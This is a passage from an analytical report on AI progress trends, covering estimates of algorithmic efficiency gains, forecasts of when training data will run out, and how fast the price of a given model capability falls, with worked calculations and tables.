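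The rate also depends on which older algorithm is used as the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, the efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the same models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

The past trend may not predict how capability will grow if compute stops growing. Forecasters usually treat capability as algorithm quality times training compute, or A × T, and calculate A from the gains that compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme alternative in which capability is min(A, T) × T. Better algorithms then help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T stays fixed, capability can't rise above T², however good the algorithms become.

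The latest figures might even understate the role of scale, because they use a constant factor of 2 for the mixture-of-experts gain. Forethought points to two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 times at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20 times at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The two studies don't agree well on the size of the gain.

### Catching up with the frontier since 2023

All of these language-model estimates concern pre-training, and they either stop at 2023 or rely on assumptions about later years. Newer models also gain from post-training, and studies that include some of that gain tend to find faster progress.

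*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from its composite index. It assumes that a model's score equals k × ln(training compute) + b, where b represents the quality of its algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but share a training recipe, and only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so efficiency grew each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. Using k from LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20. Allowing for uncertainty, the estimates range from 1 to 50.

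*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a much higher figure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer catching up can train on the stronger model's output and already knows that the goal is reachable.

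Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), he selected every model that had reached it with less compute than any before, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. At 20 points, based on eight such models between March 2023 and July 2025, the compute needed fell 8.6-fold a year. The median across thresholds was 16-fold. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

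That average depends heavily on one threshold, 45 points, where six models released within seven months gave a fall of 30,000 times a year. Without that threshold, and with the other weights unchanged, the average drops from 57 to about 25 times, so the median is clearly the safer figure.

In the discussion below *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 times per year, while the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the objection. But Grok 3 does illustrate a weakness of the method. It was the starting point for the 45-point threshold, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic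 progress.

Other objections are harder to answer. The method always selects the model with the lowest compute estimate, so underestimates tend to set the trend. Developers may have tuned recent models to the benchmarks in the index, or let test questions slip into the training data. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't include. Scher checked his result against two Qwen models. The newer one appeared 7.5 months after the older, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it was more expensive to run because it wrote much longer answers. Before post-training, the two models performed about equally.

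Scher's overall estimate was a 20-fold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. His critic's forecast was 3 × 10^23, so they disagreed much less about this test than they appeared to in their argument. Scher's interval for the forecast spans a factor of 100, so a result inside it would be only weak evidence for his rate. Artificial Analysis also changes the benchmarks in its index over time, so a fair test needs scores from the 2025 version.

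### How much of the gain is better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic" is a misleading name for the progress that added compute doesn't explain, since most of it comes from better training data. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho largely accepts that data explains much of this progress. He compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency grew 10 times a year, the newer model's training would be a million times more efficient, yet the two designs aren't all that different.

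Over those years developers moved from raw web text to heavily filtered text, much of it now written by other models. They also learned to distil, or train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Part of that saving appears only because analysts usually leave the larger model's compute out of the smaller model's total.

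Ho's own 2024 study offers only weak support. Its best fit attributed most of the gain to more efficient use of data, but a slightly different fitting procedure could attribute it to parameters instead. Ho also notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that the numbers are consistent.

The most direct test so far is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han in September 2026. They trained small models using combinations of seven public model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of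 3.7.

Upgrading the model and data together improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, with error bars from 1.49 to 1.65. That compounds to about 15 times over six years, compared with 44 if the separate gains multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply in compute, and these evidently didn't. The gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations overlapped similarly.

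Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is well below 3 times a year. They left out synthetic data, longer contexts and better tokenizers, and their runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as their largest run. The split between data and recipes could also be quite different at that size. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality.

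Measures of compute savings also miss part of what model research achieves. Much of that research keeps very large training runs from breaking down, which lets developers use more compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly points out that as chips get faster and developers link more of them together, keeping them as busy as before takes constant engineering. If a company succeeds at this, its larger runs are counted as growth in compute, and the engineering adds nothing to its measured algorithmic progress.

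### Whether the estimates of 3 times a year confirm one another

Several sources besides Ho and colleagues put the efficiency gain at about 3 times a year. Whitfill and two co-authors got that figure from a statistical model in 2025, with an interval of 2 to 40 times. Gundlach and colleagues also got 3 times, using prices, and Anthropic has used the same number for post-training. The vision study's nine-month doubling time works out to 2.5 times a year.

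These estimates confirm each other less than they seem to. Anthropic called its figure an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it. Besiroglu and Erdil co-wrote both the vision and language studies, and both studies use a scaling law that assumes steady improvement, so an error in that assumption would affect both. Whitfill's objection about selection applies to nearly every estimate that relies on models developers chose to train, including his own. The price-based figure is more independent because it starts from what people pay to run models, but that also means it measures a different kind of efficiency.

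The studies' central estimates are nearly the same, but this is partly luck. Their intervals, 1.5 to 64 and 2 to 40, are so wide that the studies would be statistically compatible even if those estimates were far apart.

Epoch AI cites a comparison that is more useful because it doesn't require fitting a formula to hundreds of mismatched models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Judging by how much extra pre-training compute earlier GPT models needed for a similar improvement, efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. That range is consistent with the 2024 estimate, which was made before gpt-oss-20b was released. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-20b partly on the output of a larger model.

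Ho himself no longer uses 3 times a year as his best guess for current progress. His guess is now around 10 times a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he says it might change from one day to the next.

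## The claim that AI is running out of training data

Developers have improved language models partly by training them on more text, but the amount of text people have written is limited. "AI is running out of data" can mean that developers will soon train models on all the usable public text written by people, that they have already done so, or that AI progress will slow as a result.

Only the forecast that developers will soon reach the limit of available text rests on data collected over time, a table of training-set sizes that Epoch AI maintains. Prominent people in the industry have said that the text has already run out, but they gave no measurements. The claimed slowdown is an inference, and the forecasters thought it unlikely.

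Press reports often fail to separate these claims. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026) cites Epoch AI's forecast and immediately adds that increasing parameters and computing power can hardly bring proportional gains any more.

### The stock of text and the size of training sets

Epoch AI's original forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projected how much text would exist and how much developers would use, to estimate when they would run out. The researchers forecast that high-quality text would run out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. They called their assumptions unrealistic, because the forecast relied on trends in data use continuing and on nobody finding a much more efficient way to use data.

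The 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues), estimates the stock from the web pages in Google's index:

stock in tokens = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^years

Here g is the yearly growth of the stock. The central values for 2024 are 250 billion pages, 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, which give about 440 trillion tokens. All three values are uncertain. A simulation that combined their ranges gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

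Much of this text isn't worth training on. The researchers judged, based on earlier filtering experiments, that developers could use 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the researchers treat as multiplying the stock by up to 5. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and counting each one three times gives about 300 trillion. Epoch AI's central estimate of the effective stock is also 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

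For the other curve, the researchers fitted a line to the logarithm of training-set size for about 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024. The sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.0, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. Since compute can't grow at its past rate forever, the researchers gave equal weight to a second projection based on how much compute developers would have. It uses the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter:

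tokens = √(20 ÷ 6 × training compute)

The combined forecast is that developers will use up the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. By then the largest training run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 100 times as much as Grok 4's training took.

Only the training-set curve is a measured trend. The stock curve starts from an estimate for a single year, and the researchers chose its growth rate, between 0% and 10% a year, by weighing several indirect clues. Their own method had suggested that Google's index hadn't grown for a decade, which is hard to believe when people create new pages every day.

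### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 forecast assumed that about half of all high-quality text came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers, and put the total at about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times with little degradation, which raised it by another factor of two to five.

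Together these changes make the stock 10 to 25 times larger. Training sets that grow 2.4-fold a year need 2.6 to 3.7 years to grow that much, so the two findings account for most of the delay.

The 2022 forecast was about right on how fast training sets would grow, but wrong to assume that only 10 trillion tokens of text were good enough to use. Its median date for using up that text was 2024, and training sets did pass 10 trillion tokens that spring, when Databricks released DBRX (12 trillion) and Meta released Llama 3 (15 trillion). Any such forecast depends on how much text developers consider usable, and in this case that amount changed by a factor of at least ten in two years.

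The old date still circulates. 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026) gives the 2026–2032 range and adds that high-quality text might run out as early as 2026, as if the 2022 and 2024 forecasts were a single estimate.

### Working out the crossing date

The date is easy to reproduce from the historical growth rate alone:

years until the crossing = ln(stock ÷ 10 trillion) ÷ ln 2.4

With 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 as the starting point, the two ends of the stock's interval and its central value give these dates:

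| Effective stock | Years from mid-2024 | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 2.6 | Early 2027 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 3.9 | Spring 2028 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 5.3 | Autumn 2029 |

A tenfold difference in the stock of text moves the date when demand exceeds it by only 2.6 years, because demand grows exponentially. Doubling the stock delays that date by less than ten months. *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes a study of 14,000 web domains, which found that the sources behind some training sets had restricted their use, in some cases by 45%. If developers lost 45% of all usable text, the date would come about eight months sooner.

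The estimated date depends about as much on the growth rate as on the size of the stock. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens, training sets would reach that size in the summer of 2027 if they grow by a factor of 3.0 a year, and around the end of 2029 if they grow by a factor of 1.9. Combining the fastest growth with the smallest stock gives mid-2026, and combining the slowest growth with the largest stock gives late 2031. This range is close to the published one.

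The forecast also assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule. Many train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. Epoch AI calculates that developers would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used 5 times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, and would have exhausted it by 2025 if they used 100 times. Llama 3-70B was trained at about 10 times the recommended ratio.

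### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open-weight models still often publish how many tokens they trained on. Tramel maintains a table of these models and quotes each token count from the developer's report. SGLang's *Day-0 Model Support* gives a token count for Ant Group's Ling-2.5-1T. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek used to train its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. The figures in the last column below start at 10 trillion tokens in mid-2024 and grow 2.4-fold a year.

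| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Trend at that date (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 20 |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 | 21 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 23 | 25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 | 39 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 41 |
| Ling-2.5-1T | February 2026 | 29 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | By June 2026 | 33 | 58 |

The largest training sets were well above the trend in the spring of 2025 and well below it a year later. None of the 2026 models in the table used as many tokens as Llama 4 Scout. About half of Kimi K2.5's total isn't pure text. Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* quotes the model's developer as saying it trained an earlier model on some 15 trillion additional tokens of mixed visual and text data. If the largest sets stay at 30 to 40 trillion tokens, the curves won't cross.

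Epoch AI's own page on training-set sizes, with models up to August 2025, gives faster growth of 3.7 times a year. From the same starting point, that rate would have led to 137 trillion tokens by mid-2026, about four times DeepSeek's figure. The table behind it apparently counts words in some rows and tokens in others, since it lists DBRX at 9 trillion and Llama 4 Scout at 30 trillion, each three-quarters of the tokens the developer reported. This hardly matters on a logarithmic scale. A more serious oddity is the figure of 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is more than six times the figure for gpt-oss-20b, released the same day. Because it comes at the end of the series, it could steepen the trend, and OpenAI would need to confirm it before it could count as a record.

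Even the disclosed totals aren't perfectly comparable with the stock. The stock estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes an allowance for repetition. Without it, usable web text comes to 51 to 204 trillion tokens (10% to 40% of 510 trillion), and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion would be between a sixth and two-thirds of that. Some of the training tokens are also machine-written, so the totals overstate how much human text developers have used.

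Of the 21 developers in Tramel's table, 17 disclosed the size of the training set for at least one model, including all ten with models from 2025 or later. But the table covers only open-weight models, and the four developers that disclosed no total (xAI, Mistral, Cohere and AI21 Labs) have no entries from 2025 or later. The 2025 entries in Epoch AI's series don't include GPT-5 or any Claude, Gemini or Grok model. There is therefore little public information about the developers most likely to be near the limit.

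*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, including the size of their training data. Training data was among the topics companies revealed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 index also used a rewritten list and a different set of companies.

For closed models, the compute formula gives a rough estimate of the number of training tokens. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would correspond to about 41 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, or about 130 trillion at ten times the recommended ratio. Both are below the central estimate of the stock, and the true figure is lower if much of the compute went into reinforcement learning.

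### Statements that the data had already run out

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024 that pre-training as people knew it would end. He argued that compute keeps growing while data doesn't, because there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI.

Reports differ on what he said next. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him as saying "now we've run out". The transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training* has "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more". In the transcript's version, he claims that the supply of data has stopped growing, which doesn't imply that anyone has used it all. Sutskever also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to a news report that Low (2024)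 reposted.

He gives no figures in any of these accounts, but the comparison of growth rates holds up well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the growth of web data at 3% a year, against a fourfold yearly increase in pre-training compute.

Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying in an interview on X that the "cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this happened in 2024. Nairametrics (2025) quotes him as including the entire internet, every book and all interesting videos. Rogelberg reports no evidence for the claim, and Musk did not reply to a request for comment.

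Taken literally, Musk's statement is almost certainly wrong. The largest training set that a developer disclosed for a 2024 model was Qwen2.5's, at 18 trillion tokens, which is 6% of the central estimate of the effective stock and 18% of the lowest. For closed models such as GPT-4, the 2024 forecast gives a figure of about 13 trillion, inferred from their compute. Its estimate for the world's online video alone is the equivalent of 1,350 trillion tokens. Musk's statement would be roughly true of the 10 trillion tokens that the 2022 forecast counted as high-quality, but Epoch AI had abandoned that definition by January 2025.

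### Repeating the same text

Much of the forecast rests on the assumption that developers can reuse text. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for different numbers of passes through the data and fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text was worth. For U tokens of distinct text and p passes it is roughly

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(p − 1) ÷ 15))]

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) cites the constant of about 15 for standard language models. Four passes over the same text are worth 3.7 times the original amount, nearly as good as four times as much fresh text. Forty passes are worth about 15 times the original amount, and further passes add almost nothing. The forecast's cap of 5 is therefore fairly cautious.

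The formula can only rise or level off, but in practice too much repetition does harm. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that a model trained on the same text for long enough gets worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

Four even passes over a whole collection may do almost no harm, but uneven repetition, such as hidden duplicates in a web crawl, can do harm much earlier. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of the training tokens and varied how many times each one appeared. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, and that number tended to be lower for larger models. At the largest scale, the worst setting produced a model no better than one trained without repetition on about two-thirds of the compute.

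Other experiments have stretched scarce data further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited models to 200 million tokens of web text but placed no limit on compute. It found gains from heavy regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training text, and from ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), these techniques continue to save data well past the point where a model trained in the ordinary way starts to memorize. The gains also held for larger datasets, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 165,000 times as much text as the main experiments used.

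Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one, also benefit much more from repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* found that they outperformed standard models when data was scarce and compute was plentiful.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to train on. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that synthetic text and rewritten web pages made up 55% of the training mix for Phi-4, according to Tramel's table. Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee, was trained on 17 trillion tokens, of which over 8 trillion were synthetic. A few months before Phi-4, Meta said it used no synthetic data in pre-training Llama 3.1.

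Models may not be able to train on one another's output indefinitely. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues found that a model trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually loses the rare cases in the original data and drifts towards the average, which they called model collapse. Developers might cause it by accident, since more and more of the web is machine-written. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

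The 2024 forecast had already reviewed the first replies, in which several research groups found that mixing human and synthetic text, or using more varied training data, reduces the damage. Synthetic data also works well where a program can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games, because the developer can discard wrong answers before training on the rest. It was less clear in 2024 whether this would work for ordinary prose, which is harder to check.

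Developers' current methods are quite different from the experiments that produce collapse. They keep a large share of human text and choose what synthetic text to generate. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data, and gives the risk of collapse as its reason. Phi-4 and Trinity Large show that a developer can train a working model on text that is about half synthetic. They don't show how many generations of models could learn this way, and neither developer has published a comparison with an equally large set of purely human text.

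Synthetic data also depends on human writing. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had another model rephrase existing web pages, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Rephrasing makes more use of existing writing but may add little new knowledge. Some sources of new knowledge are shrinking. 爱范儿 reports that monthly questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell from over 200,000 to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

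### Whether a shortage has slowed progress

There is no sign so far that a shortage of training data has slowed AI progress. Capability scores have grown faster since 2024, even though the largest disclosed training sets stopped growing in 2025. Developers have relied more on post-training and better data instead. Musk's claim that the data ran out in 2024 seems far more likely to be wrong than right, in which case the effect of running out remains untested. If he was right, running out did little harm.

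Sutskever's remarks have proved more accurate. He expected developers to change how they train models and to turn to synthetic data and reasoning systems, and they largely have. But OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months before he spoke, so he was partly describing what was already happening.

The forecasters never predicted that progress would stop. In 2022 they estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, based on a poll of Epoch AI's staff. In 2024 they expected synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient methods to overcome the shortage. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance that insufficient data would halt scaling at 10%. These are all expert impressions, although they accompany a measured series.

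Some people are still pessimistic about scaling. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI describes scaling as hitting limits. Even if scaling is hitting limits, progress would slow only if developers had no other equally good way to improve their models.

A shortage could still appear first in particular areas. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as areas where data is already scarce. A total for the whole web can't show these shortages. Synthetic data can probably make up for them more easily in code and mathematics than in medicine, where checking an answer may take a clinical trial.

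If the general stock did run out, developers could keep making models larger without adding text. Epoch AI estimates that with 300 trillion tokens, they could use up to 100 times more compute this way before the gains levelled off. At the recent growth rate of 5 times a year, the full increase would take just under three years. A developer that exhausted the stock in 2028 and found no other remedy would therefore reach the plateau around 2031.

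## The claim that the price of a given capability falls tenfold a year

Most companies charge for the use of their models by the token, with one price per million tokens of input and a higher one per million tokens of output. They publish these prices, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of the price pages, so researchers can build a price series from public records.

The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

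Several groups have measured the decline, and tenfold a year is a reasonable middle figure for the fall in the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. But published rates range from about twofold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, the score, the period and whether the price is per token or per finished task. The claim doesn't apply to the best model available at a given time, which has often become more expensive to run.

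### The endpoints behind the popular figures

Altman's evidence was a single comparison. In the full passage, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Altman says the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends*, a 2025 analysis, lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50, a fivefold fall. These prices are averages that weight input three times as heavily as output. Altman was probably thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released in July 2024 at $0.26, about 144 times cheaper than GPT-4.

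Whether GPT-4o mini offered the same "level of AI" as GPT-4 depends on the test. It beat GPT-4 on hard mathematics problems and in blind votes by users, but scored below GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The cheapest model in the table that had reached 86% by then was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19. The price therefore fell by a factor of 4 a year if the second endpoint is GPT-4o, 11 if it is Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 40 if it is GPT-4o mini.

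The other famous number comes from a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8% at $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, when the cheapest model was Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. The report described this as a fall of more than 280-fold in about 18 months, though the two dates are 22 months apart. That fall would be 43-fold per year over 18 months, but is about 21-fold per year over 22 months.

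The starting point matters even more than that slip. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 at $2, a tenfold cut in just over three months. If the series starts with that model, the price falls about eightfold a year.

Appenzeller (2024), in *Welcome to LLMflation*, published a rate of "10x every year" three months before Altman. For each month, Appenzeller, who works at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU. In November 2021 that was GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens, and three years later it was a small Llama model at $0.06. The price had fallen 1,000-fold, or exactly tenfold a year. For a score of 83%, it fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year. The search covered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Appenzeller judged the fit by eye against a line drawn at tenfold a year. But unlike Altman's comparison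 of two models, this was a dated series with a stated selection rule.

### Following the cheapest model that reaches a score

Epoch AI used the same idea more systematically. It took a benchmark score that was a record when set, went through later models in date order, and kept each one that matched the score at a lower price than any before it. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price.

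For GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the rule selects six models.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
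| December 2024 | Phi-4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, and a line joining the first and last prices falls about 26-fold a year. Neither rate describes the path very well, because the price fell 46-fold between late February and early May 2024 and then barely moved for seven months.

Epoch AI repeated this for six benchmarks and a range of scores, and found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. The slowest decline was on the coding test HumanEval, where the price of matching a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell by a factor of about 9 a year over 18 months. The fastest was on GPQA Diamond, this time at GPT-4o's score of 53%. That rate is based on four models over seven months, and most of the fall is due to the last of them, Phi-4. Without Phi-4, the rate would be a factor of 29 a year, based on three models, one fewer than Epoch AI's minimum.

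The rates behind the median of 50 therefore vary widely. On the same science test, the price of reaching one score fell by a factor of 40 a year, and the price of reaching a higher score fell by a factor of 900. The higher scores also have shorter price histories, because no model reached them until 2024, when prices were falling fastest. When Epoch AI dropped all data from before 2024, the median rose from 50 to 200. So the spread reflects both how hard the task is and which months the data cover, and one can't tell from this dataset how much each contributes. The estimates also aren't independent, since they all draw on the same 36 prices.

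When a series is short, the estimated trend also depends on how the line is fitted. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fitted costs on the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot in three ways, minimizing errors in cost, errors in date or a mixture of the two. The halving times were 2.4, 1.0 and 1.4 months, which correspond to costs falling by factors of about 31, 3,200 and 365 a year.

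All of these rates also depend on benchmark scores, which tuning and leaked test questions can inflate. Epoch AI warned that tuning seemed to have become more common since 2024.

### Price per token and cost per task

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 series because they write far more tokens than other models do. What a user pays for a piece of work is

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

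and the two factors can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older model and a new reasoning model both answer a set of science questions, and ignore the small cost of reading the question.

| | Older model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens written per question | 500 | 10,000 |
| Cost per question | $0.005 | $0.02 |
| Share answered correctly | 20% | 80% |
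| Cost per correct answer | $0.025 | $0.025 |

The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the cost per question has risen fourfold. The last row divides the cost of a question by the chance of getting it right. By that measure, the cost of a correct answer hasn't changed, provided the user can recognize a correct answer and the older model's repeated tries are independent. The tries usually aren't independent, and a question too hard for the older model may stay too hard however often the user asks it.

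A capability can also get cheaper while the price per token rises, so token prices alone can suggest the wrong trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) examines the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens for this in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

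### Separating algorithms from competition and hardware

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) is the most careful attempt to track the cost of whole tasks. It uses old price snapshots from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the cheapest provider for each model, and multiplies these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gave 138 observations of 93 models for GPQA Diamond, somewhat fewer for practice versions of the AIME mathematics competition, and only 21 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

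Instead of fixing one score, they fitted all scores at once:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years. The middle term accounts for the higher cost of better models, so β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The main sample keeps only models on the price-performance frontier, those for which no earlier model was both better and cheaper.

| Benchmark | Frontier models (90% interval) | Open-weight frontier models | All models |
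|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 times | 3.8 times |
| AIME practice tests | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models | 1.6 times |

The researchers summarize this as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The interval for SWE-bench Verified extends below 1, so those data are compatible with rising costs. Within GPQA Diamond the rate again depends on the score, from 1.7 times a year for the weakest group of models to 31 times for the strongest. The researchers removed cases where a model's price had gone up, reasoning that this mostly happened when cheap providers stopped offering old models. Removing them probably makes the declines look slightly faster.

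To find the part due to algorithms, they first tried to take out competition. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so companies that sell access to one can't charge much more than the computing costs them. The open-weight decline should therefore reflect technical progress, and any faster decline among other models should reflect shrinking profit margins. They then divided by the improvement in hardware. If the same computing costs 30% less each year, hardware accounts for a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43:

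GPQA Diamond: 4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2

AIME practice tests: 4.7 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.3

This is the source of the price-based estimate that algorithms get about 3 times more efficient a year, which is close to the usual figure for training. The title of the work cited for hardware gives the improvement in performance per dollar as about 30% a year. Using that factor of 1.3 would raise the two results only slightly, to about 3.5 and 3.6.

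The choice of sample matters more. Among all open-weight models, including those off the frontier, the figure after the hardware correction is 1.9 times a year for AIME and 0.85 for GPQA Diamond, where 0.85 means the price did not fall. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably point out that developers of the other models may have been aiming for speed or for abilities these benchmarks don't test. But "3 times a year" then describes only the models that happened to do best on price and score together. Like the estimates for training, it also includes gains from better data and from imitating larger models. The share due to competition also varies by benchmark. Dividing the rate for all frontier models by the open-weight rate gives a factor of 1.2 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME.

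### Estimates from 2026

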